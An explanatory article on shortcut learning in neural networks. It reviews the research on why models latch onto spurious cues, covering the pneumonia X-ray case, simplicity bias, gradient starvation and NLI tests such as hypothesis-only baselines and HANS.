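# Shortcut learning in neural networks and its diagnosis with gradient saliency and causal tracing

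## What a shortcut is, and the background to the methods

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a superficial cue, so it gives the right answers on data resembling the training data and fails when the data change. An image classifier may label cows correctly by responding to the grass around them, and then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such failures under one name and gave the term its usual definition. Neural networks are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, researchers have to find out after training which rule it has learned.

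Researchers have three main sources of evidence about shortcuts in language models. They can edit a text and record how the answer changes, compute how sensitive the answer is to each input word, and alter the model's internal activations while it runs.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment. They made 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half containing a single star and half a single moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. They used these images to train a network with three fully connected layers of 1,024 units each, meaning that every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The network classified all the training images correctly and also did well on new images with the same placement. Its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, on 2,000 images in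 which the shapes could be anywhere.

The network had learned a rule based on location. Neither a shape's vertical position nor its horizontal position predicts the label alone, so the network must have combined the two. But the rule has nothing to do with the features that define a star.

A convolutional network trained on the same 4,000 images scored 100% on both the training images and the rearranged ones. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters over the whole image, and this one averaged the results over all positions before classifying it, which left it little access to location. So the two architectures learned different rules from the same data and training objective. The test varied only location, so it does not show that the convolutional network recognises shapes. The moons are smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would also work, wherever the shapes lie.

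### Four sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues describe four sets of rules, each contained in the one before. The first holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. The second holds the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on fresh examples of the same kind, as a rule that had only memorised 4,000 pictures would. The third holds the rules that also work on those fresh examples, including shortcuts. The fourth holds the intended solution, the rule that the designers wanted, which keeps working when the data change.

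The boundaries correspond to kinds of test. An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test uses new examples from the same distribution as the training data, usually because both sets come from a random split of one collection. An o.o.d. ("out of distribution") test uses data that differ systematically from the training data. The possibilities for stars and moons are as follows.

| Rule | Training images | i.i.d. test | o.o.d. test: random location | o.o.d. test: random size |
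|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorised training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location of the shape | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Outline of the shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

No i.i.d. test, however large, can separate the last three rows. An o.o.d. test can, but it detects a shortcut only if it changes the cue the shortcut relies on, so its designer must already suspect that cue. This limitation is a major reason to use methods for examining the model itself.

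The location rule also shows why "failure to generalise" is a slightly misleading description. The network generalised well to thousands of positions within the familiar quarters. Geirhos and colleagues describe the problem as generalisation in an unintended direction. The direction depends on the network's architecture, training data, training objective and optimisation method together.

### The pneumonia classifier

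The best-known real case comes from medicine. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

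They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen radiograph with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A network can score higher on the pooled images than on either source by ranking most Mount Sinai images above most NIH images, whatever the lungs look like. A rule that ignored the radiograph and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

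Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of its decisions highlighted many parts of the image, including a metal token that technicians place at the edge to mark left and right. Retellings tend to treat the two networks as one. Geirhos and colleagues, for instance, write as if the pneumonia network itself had identified hospitals with near-perfect accuracy. The hospital network's accuracy shows that the images contain information about which hospital they came from, but not whether the pneumonia network used it.

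Better evidence that the network uses the hospital to predict pneumonia comes from an experiment on the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different splits between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the trained network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the network scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease therefore improved the score only on the training hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the rise at the training hospitals is large, and reversing the split produced the same pattern.

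Overfitting does not explain this, because every score comes from images outside the training set, and the researchers ended training when performance on a separate tuning set stopped improving.

### Older names and neighbouring terms

Psychologists knew about this problem long before computer scientists did. In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, but he was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions and failed when he could not see them. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote in which laboratory rats seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning. Computer vision researchers called the same concern dataset bias.

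Researchers have never settled on a shared vocabulary for shortcut learning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that research communities with the same goal use different names for their work and cite mostly their own members. The most careful attempt to sort the terms is a survey by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They define a spurious correlation as a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that is not relevant to the task. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A dataset can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given model never exploits.

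Steinmann and colleagues' running example is a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a watery background correlates with the label in the world as well as in the photographs. Now suppose that one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them. The signature correlates with the label only because of how the data were collected. They call the background correlation world-induced and the signature correlation sampling-induced. A larger and better collection may remove the sampling-induced correlation, but the world-induced one will remain in any accurate sample of the world.

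"Confounder" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. In causal inference, it means a common cause. A bird's anatomy affects both where it lives and which class it belongs to, so anatomy is the confounder that makes background and label correlate. Many machine learning papers instead apply the word to the cue itself, which in this example is the background. Delzer and Bender, for instance, give each image a "confounder label" that records whether a watermark or other artefact is present. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the causal meaning and calling the cue a shortcut feature, which is clearer.

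### Who decides what was intended

The definition of a shortcut depends on what the intended solution is, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is subjective. A designer who wanted to classify habitats from the same bird images would regard the background as the relevant feature and the bird as the distraction.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers make this judgement in practice. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but only 12 of the 287 machine learning papers in their sample relied on a causal definition. Far more judged a correlation by whether it would hold on new data (126 papers), whether it was relevant to the task (104), whether using it would do harm (80), or whether a human would use it (53). Some papers applied several of these criteria.

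All four criteria give the same result for the hospital cue, but they give different results for another example that Zech and colleagues discuss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so in archives of radiographs a visible tube is a good sign that the patient has the condition. A network that detects tubes might work well at many hospitals, because the treatment is much the same everywhere. It would be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have no tube yet. The network would pass an o.o.d. test built from other hospitals' archives but fail one built from untreated patients.

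Bell and Wang argue that no rule holds up under every conceivable change in the data, so a demand for generalisation means little until someone specifies which data. The concept of a shortcut is still not arbitrary, because once the designers have stated the task and the conditions of use, whether a rule fails under those conditions is a matter of fact. But since people have to set these terms, no diagnostic method can identify a shortcut by itself. A method may establish that an actor's name drives a model's classification of a film review, but a person still has to judge that the name should be irrelevant.

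### Causes in the world and causes in the model

The metal token on a radiograph has no effect on the patient's lungs, but it can be a cause of a classifier's output. In that case, changing the token's pixels while holding the rest of the image fixed changes the output. A cue can therefore be "non-causal" with respect to the disease and still cause the classifier's diagnosis, because the patient and the classifier are different systems.

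Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, build their argument on this separation. They treat the inputs of a model as causes of its output and stay neutral about how the corresponding features relate to one another outside the computer. A small example of theirs shows what goes wrong otherwise. Take a model that returns its first input and ignores the second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and data in which the two inputs are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. The average output is 1/2. Among the cases where x₂ happens to be 1, the average output is 1:

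E[f | x₂ = 1] = 1.

An observer would conclude that x₂ matters. Now set x₂ to 1 by hand and let x₁ vary as it usually does. The average stays where it was:

E[f | do(x₂ = 1)] = 1/2.

The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks an intervention as opposed to an observation. The distinction affects explanation tools such as Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. When both inputs are 1, the ignored input's Shapley value is 1/4 using the observational average and 0 using the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model. However, interventions can create inputs that never occur in the data, such as x₂ = 1 with x₁ = 0, and a trained network's behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

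Observational mistakes are easy to make with language data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) selected ten cues that predicted a label in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They then had a large language model rewrite examples to remove a cue without changing the relation between the sentences, and measured the change in a trained classifier's output. By this test, BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a better training recipe, relied on six.

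The odds of the associated label were about ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no" (odds ratio 10.01), but neither model relied on this pattern. The rewriting is an imperfect intervention because removing a phrase can change other properties of a sentence. Still, the result is evidence against inferring a model's shortcuts from its training data alone.

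Causal questions are much easier to answer about a network than about a patient's illness in one respect, because anyone with access to the network can rerun it with one factor changed. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats a trained model as a complete causal graph, in which input features cause the values in intermediate layers and those cause the output. It also distinguishes two senses in which a model might use a cue. A cue is necessary for an output if changing the cue would change the output, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the output whatever the other features are. For example, an actor's name might change a lukewarm review's classification to positive but have no visible effect on a scathing review, in which case the name is sometimes necessary for a positive classification but never sufficient.

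### Language models in outline

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which the intermediate layers of that causal graph have a regular structure. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the list has 768 entries. The model also receives information about each token's position in the text.

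The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2 and in the standard BERT. Throughout the stack each position in the text keeps its own running vector, and each layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts:

- **Attention heads** move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the running vector. In BERT a head can draw on the whole text, in GPT-2 only on the current token and earlier ones. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve heads in each layer.
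- **The MLP** (multilayer perceptron) is a small fully connected network that processes each position separately. It can transform what the heads have brought to a position but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere.

The activation of any of these components is the vector it produces for a given input. In a film-review classifier that relies on an actor's name, information about the name starts at the name's position and must reach the position from which the model computes its prediction. Only attention heads can move it there.

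The model converts its final vector into logits, which are raw scores. GPT-2 predicts the next token by producing one logit for every token in its vocabulary, while a review classifier produces one for "positive" and one for "negative". To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total of these results. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "positive" is 2 higher than the logit for "negative", "positive" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Researchers often measure an effect by the change in this logit difference, which reflects the relative probability of two answers and is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers both logits equally.

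A gradient is a list of slopes. The function f(a, b) = 3a − 2b has the gradient (3, −2), so increasing a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and increasing b by 0.01 lowers it by 0.02. Training uses the slopes of the model's error with respect to its parameters to determine how to adjust them. Gradient saliency keeps the parameters fixed and computes the slopes of an output, such as the logit for "positive", with respect to the embeddings of the input words. A token with a 768-number embedding has 768 slopes, which a saliency method must condense into a single score.

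A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the input, but deleting a word is a large change. For example, a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that has a slope of zero at x = 3. The gradient there makes x look irrelevant, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

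## Why neural networks learn shortcuts

A correct answer reduces a network's training error by the same amount whether the network used a shortcut or the intended method. Geirhos and colleagues name two conditions for shortcut learning. The data must offer a shortcut opportunity, a cue that predicts the label but that the designers did not mean the network to use. Training must also be discriminative, meaning that the network can rely on any feature that is enough to tell the classes apart.

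Shortcuts often come from ordinary regularities in the data, which larger datasets usually contain too. For example, grazing animals stand on grass, and one image network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. When grass is enough to predict the label, discriminative training doesn't push the network to learn what a sheep looks like. Similarly, standard image classifiers label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, because texture is enough to separate most classes in the usual photo collections. A classifier can identify cats by any feature that the other classes lack, without learning the combination of shape, fur and proportions needed to draw one.

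### Four sources of inductive bias

When a dataset allows both a shortcut and the intended solution, a network learns whichever is easier for it. The assumptions that make one solution easier than another are called the network's inductive bias, and Geirhos and colleagues trace them to four sources, including architecture and training data. Convolutions, for example, make it harder for a network to use location, which discourages the location rule for stars and moons. Experimenters have also made image classifiers depend less on texture by changing the training images.

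The third source is the loss function, a measure of how wrong or uncertain the model's answers are, which training reduces. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, but a modified loss can force the network to use all the available information. The last source is the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. With large update steps, it tends to find simple patterns shared by many examples, while with small steps it more easily learns complex patterns and memorises individual cases.

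### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's complexity before training any networks. They used the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify the data perfectly with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples have values above zero and all negative ones below, and four if the two classes alternate across five bands of values.

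"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" trained networks on datasets in which one simple feature and many banded features each predicted the label perfectly. A banded feature's values fall into bands that alternate between the classes. After training, scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the banded features together had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent. Four standard image networks showed the same preference when trained on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, using the digit and ignoring the vehicle.

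Networks also preferred a simple feature when it was less reliable than the banded features. The simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and the banded features allowed 100%, but the networks scored about 95% on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Simplicity bias therefore lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result under narrow assumptions. The network has one hidden layer and small random starting weights, and the data contain one simple feature, one three-band feature and otherwise pure noise. The proof shows that the network soon classifies almost perfectly while its weights on the three-band feature have barely changed, but it covers only a short period of training.

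### A worked example

Simplicity in this sense cannot explain why a network prefers one simple feature over another. Logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, shows another way for a shortcut to gain an advantage.

Take ten film reviews with labels y = +1 (positive) or −1 (negative). The stable feature x₁ is the opinion expressed in the review and always equals y. The shortcut feature x₂ records which of two actors the review names. It equals 5y in nine reviews and −5y in the tenth, so it is less reliable but on a larger scale. The model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability. Under cross-entropy, each review pushes each weight by

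y × x × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient, with its sign reversed so that positive numbers mean "increase the weight", is the average push over the ten reviews.

Both weights start at zero, so p is 1/2 for every review. Every review pushes w₁ by 0.5. Nine reviews push w₂ by 2.5 and one pushes it by −2.5, for an average of 2.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.05 and 0.20. The nine typical reviews now have a score of 0.05 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.05 in the correct direction, which gives p = 0.74. Almost all of that score comes from the actor's name. But because p has risen, those nine reviews now push w₁ by only 0.26 each. The table continues the calculation and compares it with training on the stable feature alone.

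| Updates so far | w₁ (opinion) | w₂ (name) | Gradient for w₁ | Gradient for w₂ | Gradient for w₁ if the name is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

After three updates, the stable feature (the opinion) receives less than half the gradient it would have received without the name. The tenth review, in which the name predicts the wrong label, stays misclassified for about a hundred updates, whereas a model trained without the name classifies all ten reviews correctly after one update. If x₂ had a smaller scale, ±1 instead of ±5, the first gradient would be larger for the opinion (0.5) than for the name (0.4).

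### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation after observing that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters.

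"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proposes spectral decoupling, which penalises large logits instead of large weights so that the network cannot keep growing more confident from one feature. The paper tests it on handwritten digits coloured red or green, where colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A network trained the ordinary way classified 23.7% of the test images correctly, and one trained with spectral decoupling classified 68.4% correctly. The second network still learned the colour cue, but it also learned the digits' shapes.

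This test is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. The designers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them and colour was the better predictor in training. Any method that maximised training accuracy would have used colour. The researchers also tuned their settings on the test data.

A second experiment avoids the problem of noisy labels. It uses celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, which is visible in the picture. Few of the blond people are men, so gender is a shortcut feature. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men, the worst group, to 83%, from 40% with ordinary training.

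### Why a shortcut can persist

In the worked example, the stable feature, the opinion, eventually contributes more to the score than the actor's name. The name's contribution settles at about 1.1, while the opinion's keeps growing slowly. To explain lasting failures, theorists study the solution to which training converges. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which gets every training example right by at least a fixed amount, the margin, using the smallest possible weights. For the ten reviews, that classifier gives the actor's name zero weight.

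Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why models still learn shortcuts in tasks this easy. Their theory assumes a linear classifier and a stable feature that determines the label and has the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut cue is a separate input that takes two values in training and is independent of the stable feature within each class. Under these conditions, they found two causes of failure.

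One cause of shortcut learning is slow convergence, which has been called a statistical skew. The shortcut cue's share of the model's score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly when the cue is more reliable. Any realistic training run therefore ends with the model still relying partly on the shortcut. In an experiment that confirmed the effect in neural networks, images in which the cue agreed with the label were duplicated until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. The networks came to rely more on the cue, even though the duplicates added no new images.

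The other cause, a geometric skew, affects even the max-margin classifier. On real images, separating more examples by their stable features takes larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue for most examples and the stable features only for the few where the cue is wrong.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse failure in a similar setting. The data contain a stable feature that always predicts the label, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time and ten times as large, and 298 noise inputs. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. When the researchers reversed the shortcut, the model scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

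The model relies on the shortcut because max-margin training favours small weights. To reach a margin of 1, the stable feature needs a weight of 1, while the shortcut needs only 0.1. The shortcut gets about a hundred training examples wrong, and the model corrects those by memorising their noise. New examples have different noise, so the correction fails on them. Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut outweighs the stable feature whenever the training set and the shortcut's scale are large enough, the shortcut fails on less than a tenth of the training examples, and there are enough noise inputs relative to those failures. The model does not need more parameters than examples for this to happen.

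Here the stable feature suffices, so the best predictor ignores the cue. The common explanation of shortcuts, that the cue carries extra information during training and the best predictor therefore uses it, doesn't apply. Puli and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the loss instead, and propose losses that favour equal margins on all examples. On online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of demographic groups act as a shortcut, four such losses raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 60% to between 68% and 70%.

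Pezeshki and colleagues derived one of the four, spectral decoupling, from gradient starvation, so its success does not show which explanation is right. Puli and colleagues support their own account by pointing out that the method also works on their linear task, where a key assumption of the starvation theory is false.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied the two properties that determine which features a network relies on: predictivity, or how often a feature indicates the correct label, and availability, or how easily the network can extract it. They controlled availability by amplifying a feature or passing it through extra nonlinear transformations. They compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, because some use of a correlated cue can be optimal.

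When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. If that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, for example when it was right 85% of the time and the other feature was right 90% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In pictures containing a circle and a square, a convolutional network relied too much on whichever shape was larger. This may explain why backgrounds influence networks. With photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds, enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background improved accuracy.

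Linear models showed almost no bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues used features that overlap between the classes, so no linear rule separates the classes perfectly. Logistic regression then has a single best solution, and amplifying a feature only makes its weight smaller. Perfectly separable data allow many solutions, and the preference for small weights determines which one training finds. Hermann and colleagues also proved that networks with one nonlinear hidden layer favour the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof assumes very wide networks and tightly clustered data, and approximates the effect of the nonlinearity.

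### Do networks always learn the easiest solution?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". They add that what is easy depends on the combination of architecture, data, loss and optimiser. This makes the claim hard to test, because whatever rule a network learns, one can say it was easy for that combination. The claim is informative only if researchers measure how easy a rule is before they see whether the network learns it.

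The number of boundary pieces and the degree of amplification are measures of this kind, but they work only on artificial data whose features the experimenters designed. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the field has no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and they offer one only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) used description length to measure how easily a feature can be extracted from a language model. Description length is roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the model's activations, so a shorter length means the feature is easier to extract.

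Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used description length to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. They assign each rule a total cost of

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the average number of bits per example lost through imperfect predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and loses half a bit per example, while the intended solution takes 1,100 bits and loses nothing. The shortcut is cheaper below 2,000 examples and the intended solution above.

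In experiments on coloured digits that also carried watermarks, the networks changed features in the order the theory predicted. More data first moved them from colour to shape. Still more data can lead them to memorise complicated cues such as the watermarks, which are more predictive than shape in training but fail elsewhere.

The controlled experiments support the claim that networks use available features more than the features' predictivity justifies. Networks don't always learn the simpler rule, however. With enough data, they learn a more complex one if it predicts better.

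### Scale, pretraining and diverse data

Most of these results come from small networks trained from scratch, but current language models are far larger and learn from huge collections of text before any task-specific training. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues reported that this pretraining had not removed shortcuts from BERT and GPT-2. Work since 2025 has found shortcuts in much larger models.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data from separate collections, and accidental features of a collection can become cues for the behaviour it teaches. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. An automated search found similar misplaced behaviours in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 models,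 and most persisted when the prompts were rephrased. Because the search looks for prompts that cause failures, its success rates do not measure how common the failures are in ordinary use.

The training data of those models are secret, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model with published data. They traced many of its failures to correlations in the post-training examples. Many of these learned patterns persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that larger models still make false statements because of spurious correlations in training text, and make them with high confidence.

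Showing that a model learned a shortcut from its training data requires evidence about that data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, and perform worse when a familiar structure appears in a different area. Its authors call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on the dataset containing the correlation. They did not test reasoning models.

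Pretraining can reduce reliance on shortcuts if later training leaves most of the model unchanged. *Belief-Sim* (2026) adapted Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to predict which people are susceptible to misinformation. When the researchers trained only the final classification layer, removing the shortcut features they had identified changed almost no predictions. When they trained all the parameters, the effect was usually still small, but for Qwen on one dataset 11% of predictions changed. These results are evidence only about the features the researchers removed, not about other shortcuts the models may have used.

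The case for making training data more diverse is clearer than the case for adding more of it. In Marty and colleagues' theory, varied training environments make a shortcut less predictive, so a network needs fewer examples before the intended solution becomes preferable to the shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 spurious patterns to test 15 models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best models often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved performance even on patterns absent from the fine-tuning data, but lowered performance overall.

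## Behavioural tests: what language models do when a cue is removed or reversed

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a cue is to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. This kind of behavioural test requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can run it on commercial models whose parameters are secret. They may withhold part of the input, collect examples in which the cue suggests the wrong answer, or write a counterfactual input, which is a copy of a text edited only to remove or replace the cue.

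Researchers developed many of these designs on natural language inference (NLI), the task behind the MNLI dataset. Each NLI example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis follows from it. If the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor conflicts with it, the label is "neutral".

### Hypothesis-only baselines

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Two studies found that it could do far better. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, where the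 most common label accounts for 34.3%. On MNLI it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only neural network on ten NLI datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published result from models given both sentences.

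The clues in SNLI came from the crowd workers who wrote its hypotheses. Workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and their habits left patterns that Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artefacts. To contradict a caption, workers often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping. "Cat" also predicted contradiction, probably because many captions described dogs. To write an entailed sentence, workers made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their worked example turned a caption about two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

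Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models use these artefacts by dividing the test examples into easy ones, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it misclassified. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, and a model that used only fastText's cues would have failed nearly all of them.

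Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models ignore the premise. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and selected test examples that a simpler classifier, or one without the premise, had labelled correctly. For 300 of these, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise to make a different label correct. One hypothesis described a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this by having her walk the ox in a green field, and the edited premise had her riding it through the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same label as before, which would now be wrong.

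RoBERTa's accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but it got only 21 of 50 examples right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger overlook this exception when they describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but the overall result is still evidence that RoBERTa doesn't read only the hypothesis. They conclude that a high hypothesis-only score shows that a full model could ignore the premise, without showing that it does. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to other tasks and found that whether models ignore part of the input depends on the task and the dataset.

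The baseline is still useful as a warning about a dataset. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applied the idea to models that score answers to questions about images, and found that versions given only the text still performed unreasonably well.

### HANS and word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were following a simple rule and built examples on which that rule fails. In MNLI's training data, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is usually entailed. They counted 2,158 examples that fit this pattern and 261 that contradict it. A model could therefore do well by comparing words and ignoring their order.

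Their test set, HANS, covers this lexical overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it. The subsequence heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken string of words within it, and the constituent heuristic is to assume that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it. For each heuristic, HANS has 5,000 template-generated examples where it gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and had the following accuracy on HANS.

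| Heuristic | Premise and hypothesis on which it fails | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

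Random guessing would score 50% in every cell, so the last column is evidence of a systematic rule, not just confusion. Sentence difficulty doesn't explain the pattern either. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%). BERT did not always follow the overlap rule. It rejected 39% of the false inferences that involved conjunctions, such as concluding from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" that the actor saw the doctor, but none of those that swapped subject and object.

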